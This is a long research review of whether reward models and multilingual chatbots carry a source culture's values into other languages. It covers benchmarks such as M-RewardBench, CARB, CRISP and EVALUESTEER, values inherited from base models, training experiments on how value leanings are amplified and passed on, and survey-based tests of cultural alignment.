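M-RewardBench, the translated version of RewardBench, measures skill. In *M-REWARDBENCH* (2024), Gureja, Miranda and colleagues say they used Google Translate and removed items that depend on English, such as requests for rhymes. Language models prompted to act as judges scored about 3 points lower on average on the translated version than on the English original. Reward models that output a number, and implicit ones trained with DPO, lost more than 8 points. Among the ten best models, scores fell by an average of 6.2 points for chat and 2.3 for reasoning, where the right answer is easier to verify.

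Newer models have closed much of this gap. In 2025, the large open model Qwen3-235B scored 92.3% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* reports that a judge with only 8 billion parameters set a new record for open models.

In a check that bears more directly on values, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated answers in a sample of items. At first, the speakers agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of the items. Most disagreements were over safety prompts, where a native speaker had picked a helpful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators, and updated labels to match what the safety section was meant to test. After this and further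 filtering, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

This makes sense for a test in which refusal is correct by definition, but people may differ about how cautious a chatbot should be. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences and mention cases where a native speaker's choice reversed the English one.

Scores can also vary with language for reasons unrelated to values. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compared the scores that eight AI evaluators gave to the same content in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score highest, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. In a safety test, a Llama-based reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones when the same cutoff was used for both languages. Yet it picked the better answer in 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs.

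A uniform bonus for Ukrainian answers doesn't change the export rate, but it would affect a safety filter with a single cutoff. Because a reward model can favor a language regardless of the values expressed in it, a high average score for Hindi text is not evidence that the model favors Indian values.

### Tests of cultural knowledge

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduced CARB, a benchmark designed to test what translated benchmarks leave out. It covers ten cultures, each paired with a language, and four domains: common knowledge, values, safety, and language (such as idioms). Each of its 8,576 items has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The researchers produced the correct answers by giving strong language models reference material about the relevant culture, and the wrong answers by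 giving models material about a different culture.

Qwen3-235B did best, with an average of 76.5%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 75.9%. The best reward model with a numerical output scored 73.0%. The leading models did well on safety. Values were the hardest domain and the one where accuracy varied most between cultures.

The wrong answers to values items draw on other cultures, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model picked the one closest to its source population, so a wrong choice isn't necessarily value export. The best models also didn't score highest in English. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 71.5% in English, 81.4% in Chinese and 83.4% in German. These scores are hard to reconcile with it simply applying American or British norms everywhere, although the English items may have been harder.

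CARB also tests knowledge of a culture more than agreement with its members. Three annotators checked samples for cultural appropriateness and factual accuracy, which is different from choosing the advice they would want. A reward model could have learned that many Pakistani parents expect a say in their daughter's marriage and still score "the decision is yours" higher.

The researchers then examined what the scores depended on. They took 100 common-knowledge items each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the answers in four ways. One changed the cultural content, which should affect the score. The others removed the name of the culture, translated the answer or reworded it, which should matter much less. The best models' scores changed most when the content changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the surface alterations, so these models might reward an answer for mentioning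 "Pakistani families" whatever advice it gave. However, the experiment used facts about customs and doesn't show whether the same is true of answers about values.

Scores also depended on the languages of the prompt and answer. When the researchers translated an answer into each of the ten languages and kept the prompt the same, its score changed. The size of the change depended on the reward model and the prompt's language. Some models favored English answers. The better models were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

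The strongest argument for a separate cultural benchmark is that it predicts results that M-RewardBench misses. The researchers used 17 reward models, one at a time, to train the same language model, then tested the resulting models on cultural tasks. Differences in CARB accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, and differences in M-RewardBench accuracy for less than 10%. GPT-4o graded the open-ended tasks, so some of the cultural judgments here are an AI model's. (The same paper proposes a training method, Think-as-Locals, in which the reward model writes out cultural criteria before it judges.)

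*CRISP* tested seven general-purpose reward models by having each pick the best of 8 or 16 answers to questions about social situations in particular cultures. A good reward model should choose more appropriate answers than a random draw. The researchers used their own benchmark, NormCompass, which is scored from 1 to 5, and CultureForest, where most scores in this test were between 50 and 60.

| Who chooses | NormCompass, 8 answers | NormCompass, 16 answers | CultureForest, 8 answers | CultureForest, 16 answers |
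|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Seven general reward models | 3.61–3.82 | 3.60–3.83 | 55.3–56.7 | 54.5–56.2 |
| CRISP's 4-billion-parameter model | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.5 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general models did worse than chance, and each did worse with 16 answers than with 8. The models seem to have a weak but systematic preference for less appropriate answers, since random errors would leave the scores near 56.9. But on NormCompass, the same models mostly did somewhat better than chance. Neither result shows which culture's norms the models followed.

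The CRISP model's lead on NormCompass is partly circular because the AI judge that scores this benchmark also supplied the model's training labels. Its lead on CultureForest is more convincing.

### Default values and stated profiles

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, aimed to measure the values themselves. They matched 24 statements from the World Values Survey with prompts that people had written for PRISM. GPT-4o then wrote two opposing answers to each prompt, without mentioning the survey, and rewrote both in 16 styles, such as shorter or warmer. They combined these with 288 invented user profiles to get 165,888 comparisons, which they used to test two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

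When given no information about the user, all six reward models leaned toward secular values and, more moderately, toward self-expression. They favored answers that gave God little importance and showed little national pride or deference to authority. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. This is some of the most direct evidence that reward models have default values, and models that lean this way would export those values to more traditional populations. But the survey topics cover only 24 English conversations. The large number of comparisons comes mostly from varying the styles and profiles, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would judge other topics.

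The design also treats the less fitting answer as the opposing view. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that on abortion, for example, this answer might just be more neutral. A model that chose it would be counted as disagreeing with the user, even though it had not taken a position.

Ghate and colleagues then gave the models a description of the user, with about 200 statements of values and four of style. Even the best model chose the answer that fit the profile less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly under those conditions. The comparison still shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant facts in a long profile.

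All six models favored style over values, by about 33 percentage points on average, when one answer matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more. The gap remained when Ghate and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of value and style statements. For example, if a woman's profile says that she wants her parents' approval and likes short answers, a model might choose a brief "the decision is yours" over a long answer about seeking their blessing. Telling a reward model about a user's culture may therefore affect its choices less than developers hope.

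Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven older open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. She converted the models' scores for the answer options into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, which complicates the picture of reward models as secular and liberal. The models differed a great deal in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups by closeness of match was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

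This doesn't necessarily mean that the models hold Southern opinions. If a reward model gives two options similar scores, its probabilities are close to 50–50. That is only 5 points from a group split 55 to 45, but 40 points from one split 90 to 10. A model with no clear opinion would therefore seem closest to the most divided groups. Elle's results fit this explanation fairly well, since groups with more extreme political views matched poorly. In EVALUESTEER, the models had to choose a side, so an even split could not count as a close match.

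Elle also tried three ways of telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the instructions. Both studies give reason to doubt that a sentence like "the user is from Pakistan" would be enough to correct a reward model's defaults.

### Love, freedom and the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of where such leanings come from. A reward model starts from a language model, which is first pretrained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

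Their approach grew out of exhaustive token search. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the researcher has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. This gives an exact ranking of all possible one-token answers, so the researcher doesn't have to choose which ones to test. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

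To test this more broadly, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from psychologists' lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency concerns individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "ability," while communion concerns relationships and includes "friends" and "love." In answers about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just how common the words are.

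The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models. Llama-based reward models therefore give agency more weight than Gemma-based models do, but they don't score freedom above love in general.

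Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models underneath, both after instruction tuning and in their original pretrained form. They also compared the tuned language models as if one were a rewarded version of the other, following the logic of the implicit reward in DPO. If Gemma gives a token probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, their measure is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

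The first factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating the results. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a 10% chance and Llama gives it 40%, the measure is about 0.35. A nonsense token with a chance of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a much larger ratio, but its measure is close to zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

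### How much preference data wears the difference down

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They used the same preference pairs and training settings for both, so that only the starting model would differ. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

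The words whose scores changed most show that the preference data did influence the models. The Llama-based model came to score "marriages" and "families" higher and "decision" lower, while the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower. The preference data made the two models more similar but not identical.

With other amounts of data, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller when the models were trained on more pairs. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even that was not enough for a third base model, Qwen, which leaned toward communion more strongly than Gemma did. Two reward models built by other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the base model's values.

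These amounts are large compared with many preference datasets. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs, and the main self-training experiment by He and colleagues started with about 44,000 labeled pairs. A reward model trained on a dataset of either size could easily retain some of its base model's values.

A reward model's preference for "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever may not carry over to how it scores a 300-word reply about a disapproving family. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but only up to nine tokens. They also trained only small reward models, using a technique that adjusts relatively few parameters, and full training might have changed the inherited values more. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of the base model, because both reward models were trained on the same labels.

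### Two possible origins of source values

A value found in a reward model may therefore come from pretraining or from the people or AI system that labeled its preference pairs. The export rate doesn't distinguish between these sources. If a reward model gives the higher score to an answer telling the woman in Lahore that the decision is hers, it matches the source majority whether it learned this from American judges or from Llama's pretraining text.

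Replacing American judges with Pakistani ones would directly address values that come from labels. If the values come from pretraining, developers may need a different base model or many more labels on the topics where populations disagree. Inherited values probably persist most on topics the labels rarely cover, and few pairs in a general preference dataset are likely to be about parents and marriage.

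Self-training could make either kind of value stronger, because the model's pseudo-labels reflect everything it has learned. Suppose two reward models are trained on the same source labels and the same unlabeled Urdu text, but have different base models. On the marriage question, one gives the independence answer a lead of 1.5 and the other a lead of 1.2. He and colleagues' confidence filter requires a lead above 1.39, so only the first model would train on its own answer. A small difference inherited from the base models could then grow.

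Researchers could separate the two origins by training four reward models, one for each combination of two base models and labels from two populations. If the export rate changed mainly with the labels, the judges would be the more important source, and if it changed mainly with the base model, pretraining would be. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the dataset but did not compare labels from populations known to disagree.

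None of these studies tested a reward model before and after self-training on text from a target culture. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It adapts reward models to cultural groups in seven countries, with gains of up to 7 points over a baseline. But its method learns from the groups' own preferences, which self-training does not use.

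## Training experiments on how values are amplified and passed on

For self-training to export values, the source population's values must enter the labels, persist through training, and carry over to text the source judges never saw. Several research groups have tested these steps separately by controlling the training data and observing how a model's values change. None adapted a reward model to a new culture. Most compared groups of Americans, models told to love a certain animal, or different kinds of English text. These are stand-ins for cultures, and the steps may work differently between real ones.

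### Mixing the opinions of two groups

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mixtures of two groups' survey answers and measured which group's answers the models favored. The questions came from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew surveys of Americans. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, so every question was contested, as in a test where *q* is 100%. This left 200, 156 and 104 questions, respectively.

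The models were trained on half of the questions, each in 25 wordings, and the other half were kept out of training. There were 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers from the first group, *p*, ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

All the models began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers. Some then went through DPO, with the two groups' answers as the preference pair. Others went through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples eight answers and a program rewards those that match a target. Two other training sequences used both methods, one with DPO first and the other with GRPO first. In the main experiment, only the last training stage used the unbalanced mixture.

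If a model gives the first group's most common answer on *n*₁ questions and the second group's on *n*₂, its agreement with the first group is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The amplification score measures how far agreement overshoots the mixture:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama 3.1 8B gave the Democratic answer on 72% of the questions after supervised fine-tuning, an amplification of 12 points. When 80% of the training answers came from college graduates, it gave the graduates' answer on 97%.

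The next table averages the scores over three models and the three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Amplification on trained questions | Amplification on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Agreement can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible average amplification over these mixtures is 25 points. SFT followed by DPO reached about two-thirds of that. Of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path, 44 showed amplification on the trained questions. These results are the best available evidence that training can exaggerate an imbalance in its labels.

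The models' leaning spread to questions outside the training data, but in a weaker form, which is why their amplification scores on those questions were negative. If 90% of the training answers are Democratic and a model gives the Democratic answer to 75% of new questions, its amplification is −15 points, but it still favors Democrats. A reward model that learned the source culture's preferences about marriage might similarly apply them, more weakly, to questions about elderly parents.

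Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then stayed close to the training mixture, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers sided with Democrats on roughly 70% of the questions. Writing out reasoning may not help reward models that output a score directly.

### Why the majority gains ground

Some of this amplification arises because the model has to pick a single answer. Suppose 15 of the 25 wordings of a question are paired with the Democratic answer and 10 with the Republican one. A model that learns these proportions perfectly gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6. If it always outputs the more probable answer, it picks the Democratic one every time. If this happened on every question, training data with 60% Democratic answers would produce a model that gives the Democratic answer 100% of the time.

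Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a second score based on the model's full probabilities. Amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but didn't vanish. However, the second score has a similar problem. It measures how much closer the model's probabilities are to one group's survey results than to the other's. On many of the questions, the groups were nearly evenly split. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.6 is beyond the Democrats' 55% and gets the maximum score of 1. So a model that reproduced a 60% mixture exactly would still appear to amplify it.

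For self-training, it doesn't matter much whether the exaggeration happens in the model or in the step that turns a probability into an answer, because pseudo-labeling includes that step. A model that sides with Democrats on 72% of questions would produce pseudo-labels that do the same, and the next model would be trained on them. Liu and colleagues did not train a model this way.

A confidence filter such as He and colleagues' would stop some of it by discarding pairs on which the model is unsure, but how well the filter works depends on how the model was trained. After SFT on evenly mixed answers, the models' confidence on a question with two options corresponded to a split of roughly 79–21 or closer to even, just under the filter's threshold of 0.8. After SFT and DPO on the same mixture, it corresponded to about 95–5, so a judge trained this way would pass the filter even on questions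 where its training labels were evenly divided.

In one of the paper's robustness checks, the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, and the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers, which raises doubts about whether they learned opinions at all. This weakens the claim that values spread to new questions, since a habit of picking high numbers on agree-disagree scales could look like a shift in opinion. This shortcut is harder for reward models to learn from most preference data, where the answer order is shuffled. The arithmetic of majorities still holds, since it applies to any unbalanced labels.

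### How hard a leaning is to remove

Developers who discover value export might try to correct it with more training. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers favored Democrats on 0% to 99% of the party questions, depending on the version.

After a second round of SFT, every model reached an even split when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO was much less effective, and a balanced set of pairs left the models close to where they had started. A model first trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican when 60% of the DPO pairs favored the Democratic answer. It became neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80%.

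GRPO never brought that model out of its Republican leaning, even when the program rewarded only Democratic answers. The likely reason is in how the method scores its eight samples:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

An answer counts as good only if its reward *r* is above the group's average. If all eight samples give the same Republican answer, none is above the average, so the model has no better answer to learn from. Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO were often hard to reverse as well. When DPO came first, no mixture in the last stage restored an even split for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of 11 for Qwen and 8 of 11 for OLMo.

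Even a successful correction may mask the old leaning rather than remove it. In one test, the researchers halved the changes that the last training stage had made to the model. In models that had gone from Republican to Democratic in two stages, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped, compared with 1% in models that had been Democratic all along.

These results support the idea that a leaning lasts once a model has learned it. They suggest that DPO on a balanced mixture of source and native labels might not be enough to undo value export, and that SFT on native examples could be more effective. However, the models in this experiment trained almost entirely on opinion questions, and a leaning picked up incidentally from general chat data might be easier to remove.

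### How little ordinary preference pairs change

The main evidence against amplification comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. During training, they repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models' values changed most during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most of that change came early. Researchers trained one set of models on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and another on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. Within the first tenth of training, WildChat made a Llama model's replies on immigration more neutral by 38 percentage points. Alpaca made them more supportive. These shifts matched the datasets' own tendencies, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral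 and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, although nobody had designed either dataset to teach values.

Preference training came next, on UltraFeedback or another standard dataset, and it shifted stances much less. With UltraFeedback, DPO changed the share of any stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by at most 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That is fair for DPO but less so for SimPO, a related method that raised the share of supportive replies on climate change by 27 points.

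They attribute the small changes to the pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. This is consistent with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which found that models give a narrow range of answers.

To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Using DPO to train a Llama model to prefer the supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance. DPO therefore strengthened the model's existing leaning more easily than it reversed it, much as Liu and colleagues found.

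Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model barely changed the chatbot's values, even on these pairs. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for departing from the starting model. But they measured the chatbot's values, not the reward model's, so the reward model may have learned a strong preference that the penalty kept the chatbot from adopting.

The two experiments suggest that amplification depends on which pairs a model trains on. Liu and colleagues used only contested questions and found a lot of amplification, while ordinary pairs contain few such contrasts. Self-training on ordinary pairs may therefore leave a model's values roughly unchanged. This eases the concern about amplification but not about export, because a model that starts with source values, whether from its labels or its base model, would keep them.

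### Leanings passed on through unrelated text

Two experiments suggest that a leaning can pass from one model to another even when the training data is unrelated to it, though the effects are small. Removing material about religion and family from the unlabeled data may therefore not be enough to prevent the export of source-culture values.

In the first, Liu and colleagues used their opinionated Llama models as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one each on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and the researchers trained smaller student models on these answers. When they compared students whose teachers had opposite leanings, the students' agreement scores on the original opinion questions differed in the direction of their teachers' views.

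| Model | Gap on the teachers' trained questions | Gap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

The students picked up between 2% and 13% of their teachers' gap. With 52 to 100 questions in each test, that is a few changed answers at most. However, the students' gap was positive for every teacher path, pair of groups, student model and source of questions.

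The teachers in that experiment wrote the training answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, allowed the biased model to contribute only labels, which is closer to what happens in self-training. A neutral student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued lists of random-looking numbers and wrote five versions of each. The judge was another copy of the same model, with an instruction saying that it loved cats. For each list *y* and prompt *x*, the researchers calculated

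$$\Delta s = \log P(y \mid x, \text{cat instruction}) - \log P(y \mid x, \text{neutral instruction})$$

They labeled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs. The scoring formula has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, which Yang and colleagues used to label answers in foreign languages.

The student's answers about animals changed, although the lists contained only numbers. The researchers gave 50 multiple-choice questions about favorite animals to this student and to another trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. After DPO, the first student gave "cat" a higher probability than the second did on 82% of the questions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other animals, the figure was 96% for lions but 52% for pandas, which is about chance level.

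A second round strengthened the effect in only one of two cases, although according to the abstract it strengthens over repeated rounds. When the student trained by SFT, the second round increased the effect by 42% to 65%, but from a very low level. With DPO, where the effect on cats and lions had been much larger, the second round reduced it by 28% for lions, 38% for cats and 87% for pandas.

Magistrali and colleagues also tested a more realistic judge that chose between two lists. When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the effect was the opposite of what was expected. On all 50 questions, the student trained on the normal labels showed a weaker preference for cats than the student trained on reversed labels. Results were mixed when the bias was trained into the judge.

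Labels alone can therefore pass on a preference that has no visible connection to the text, at least between copies of one model when the judge's internal probabilities are available. Self-training meets those conditions because the labeler is an earlier version of the same model. But this is weak evidence that much of the export of source-culture values happens this way, since a preference for lions is very different from a view about parental authority, and the preference barely transferred for one of the three animals. It is still a reason to test the adapted model on contested pairs, even if its training data had none.

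### Pseudo-labels from a larger model

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* found, using English text, that pseudo-labels can clearly help a model in a new domain. Its main test moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. A larger teacher model summarized each article, and the researchers labeled that summary as preferred and the dataset's own summary as rejected.

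An AI judge then compared the trained models' summaries with the human-written ones. Llama 3.1 8B, trained by SFT on Reddit summaries, won 36% of the comparisons on news. When trained on the teacher's news summaries, it won 83%. The improvement could have come from the teacher's better writing, so the researchers also had the teacher summarize the Reddit posts. Training on those summaries gave a 44% win rate. Of the 47-point gain, about 8 points came from the teacher's quality and 39 from material in the target domain. A tenth of the synthetic data worked nearly as well as all of it.

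The new summaries also became much more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how far apart they were in meaning, with 0 meaning identical. The model trained by SFT on Reddit scored 0.46. Models trained on pseudo-labels scored 0.07 to 0.08 with DPO and similar methods, and 0.22 to 0.25 with reinforcement learning. About 10% of the pseudo-labeled model's summaries followed one template, which said what "the article discusses" and then what the author argues. The template appeared at almost the same rate in the teacher's summaries, but in only about 0.2% of human summaries. The AI judge did not penalize the repetition.

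This supports the concern that a labeler's habits can replace local ones while measured quality goes up. The way the pairs were made is also worrying, because every human summary became the rejected answer. If developers used the same method on Urdu advice columns, the model would learn to prefer the teacher's advice to every Urdu columnist's. Self-training on two model-written answers doesn't have this particular problem.

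A second test was more favorable to pseudo-labels. Models trained on a Reddit forum for engineers answered questions from a cooking forum, and sometimes discussed roast turkey as a problem of heat and fat. An ordinary AI judge barely penalized this. When the researchers told the judge to consider what cooks would expect, the win rate fell by 3.8 points for a DPO model trained only on engineering answers and rose by 3.5 points for a model trained on pseudo-labels for cooking questions. Evidently, a good teacher model can pass on a community's conventions if it has already learned them. GPT-class models have learned a great deal about how English speakers talk about cooking, but probably less about how people in Lahore discuss marriage.

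### Training in other languages

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, studied what happens when a model trains on text in the target population's language, which none of the experiments above shows. They used mT5, a family of multilingual models that are very small by current standards, and trained the models further on unlabeled text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. Before and after this training, they had the models fill in blanks in 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, in 13 languages.

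Training changed between 7% and 43% of the answers, but the changes seldom reflected the language of the training text. On average, only 14% of them were unique to one training language. Their direction depended mostly on the language used for testing. After training on the Bible, answers in German became more similar to Germans' survey answers, with the correlation rising by 0.11. Answers in Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese became less similar to survey answers from Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, with the correlations falling by 0.08 to 0.14. Training on the Quran gave the same pattern, and all the models still matched people's views poorly.

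Choenni and colleagues traced the changes back to individual training sentences. When training in two languages produced the same change, it rarely came from translations of the same sentence. They suspect that the meaning of the text often did not cause the shift. These results count against the idea that Urdu text simply teaches a model Urdu speakers' values, and equally against the idea that a model's values stay fixed during adaptation. However, the study does not fairly test the effect of locally written text, because the researchers chose texts that exist in many languages, and the Korean and Farsi versions were translations.

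More recently, in *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether training in moral reasoning carries over between languages. They had a model reason about dilemmas in English, Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi or Malay, then trained it on its own successful answers. Each dilemma came with a character whose values determined whether the correct verdict was yes, no or ambiguous. The method raised scores on the researchers' six-language benchmark by 3.7 points on average.

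Transfer between languages was uneven. Training Qwen3-4B only on Korean raised its Korean score by 9.8 points and its Hindi score by 2.1, and training only on Hindi also raised Korean by 2.1. But training on Chinese raised Korean by only 0.8, and training on Korean lowered Chinese by 0.4. Lee and colleagues conclude that transfer follows similarity in grammar and script rather than culture, since Korean and Hindi share a word order, while Korea and China share a Confucian heritage. With six languages and differences of a point or two, the evidence is only suggestive. Training only on English or only on Chinese lowered the score in that language.

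The benchmark tests whether a model can judge from a described character's point of view, a skill that could transfer without changing the model's own preferences. The training method also added a Korean answer to the training data only if it matched the verdict implied by the character's values. Reward-model adaptation lacks this safeguard.

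## Survey questions put to multilingual models

The training experiments relied on small models and on stand-ins for cultures. Other researchers ask finished chatbots value questions in several languages and compare the answers with those of people who speak each language. If training exports source-culture values, a chatbot's answers in Danish should be closer to American opinion than to Danish opinion wherever the two differ, and should remain so as its Danish improves. This pattern appears for some languages and models but not for others, and a reward model is only one of several possible causes.

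The earliest results suggested that models carry English speakers' values into other languages. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, put WVS statements to ChatGPT in five languages other than English and placed its answers on the survey's map of values. On average, the answers were 0.10 units from the position of English speakers and 0.39 units from that of speakers of the question's language. Later studies cover more models and use finer measures, and their results are less uniform.

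### Language skill and agreement with speakers

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that handle a language better also give answers closer to its speakers' values. They measured values with a value polarity score, the percentage of a population that favors a given position, such as the view that divorce is justifiable. They took 35 topics from the World Values Survey (WVS) and its European counterpart and counted an answer as in favor if it fell on the favorable side of the scale's midpoint, which gave each population 35 percentages.

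To get such a list from a model, they described a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, and asked the model to write short summaries of the ten interviews rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each summary as for, against or neither. The prompts named no country, so only the language indicated whose citizens these were. The researchers varied the wording and collected 300 responses for each model and language, of which between 111 and 299 were usable.

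The alignment score is the rank correlation between the model's list and the population's. It equals 1 when the topics have the same order of popularity in both, even if the levels differ, so a good score doesn't rule out value export. For example, if 80%, 40% and 20% of a population favor three positions, and the model's imaginary citizens favor them at rates of 100%, 60% and 40%, the score is 1, even though most of the imaginary citizens favor the second position and most of the population doesn't.

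The study tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. It measured language skill as the average score on standard tests, which included Danish idioms and the Brazilian bar exam. Among the Gemma models, greater skill was associated with better alignment in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, where the regression coefficient was 0.11. The coefficients for Portuguese (0.09) and Danish (0.01) were not statistically significant, and the Dutch coefficient was significantly negative (−0.19).

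Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. That is plausible, since the smallest Gemma model scored 11.5% on Danish idioms and even GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82%. But each family has only three models, so one unusual model could change the slope.

Consistency predicted alignment better than skill did. A model's scores on different wordings of the same topics matched each other less closely than scores from repeated samples of human respondents, which correlate at 0.66 to 0.84. The best alignment scores were about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so a survey of another country would usually have been a better guide to Danish opinion than any of the six models.

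The researchers also checked whether each model's answers were closer to Americans' than to those of people in the language's native countries. This was true of five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In English, all six were closer to Americans than to English-speaking countries in general. The bias was weaker in the larger Gemma models in Dutch and in the later OpenAI models in Danish. If the models had simply carried American values over from English training data, they should have leaned American in Portuguese too.

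Like CARB's test of cultural knowledge, the imaginary interviews measure which opinions a model attributes to people, not which ones it favors.

### Changing the language of the questionnaire

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 WVS questions and data from 66 countries and territories. They had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, write down what percentage of people would choose each option. With *D_M* for the model's percentages, *D_c* for country *c*'s and *N* for the number of options, the score for one question is

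$$1 - \frac{W(D_M, D_c)}{N-1}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, measured in steps along the answer scale. If answers to a four-option question must move an average of 0.3 steps for the two distributions to match, the score is 0.9.

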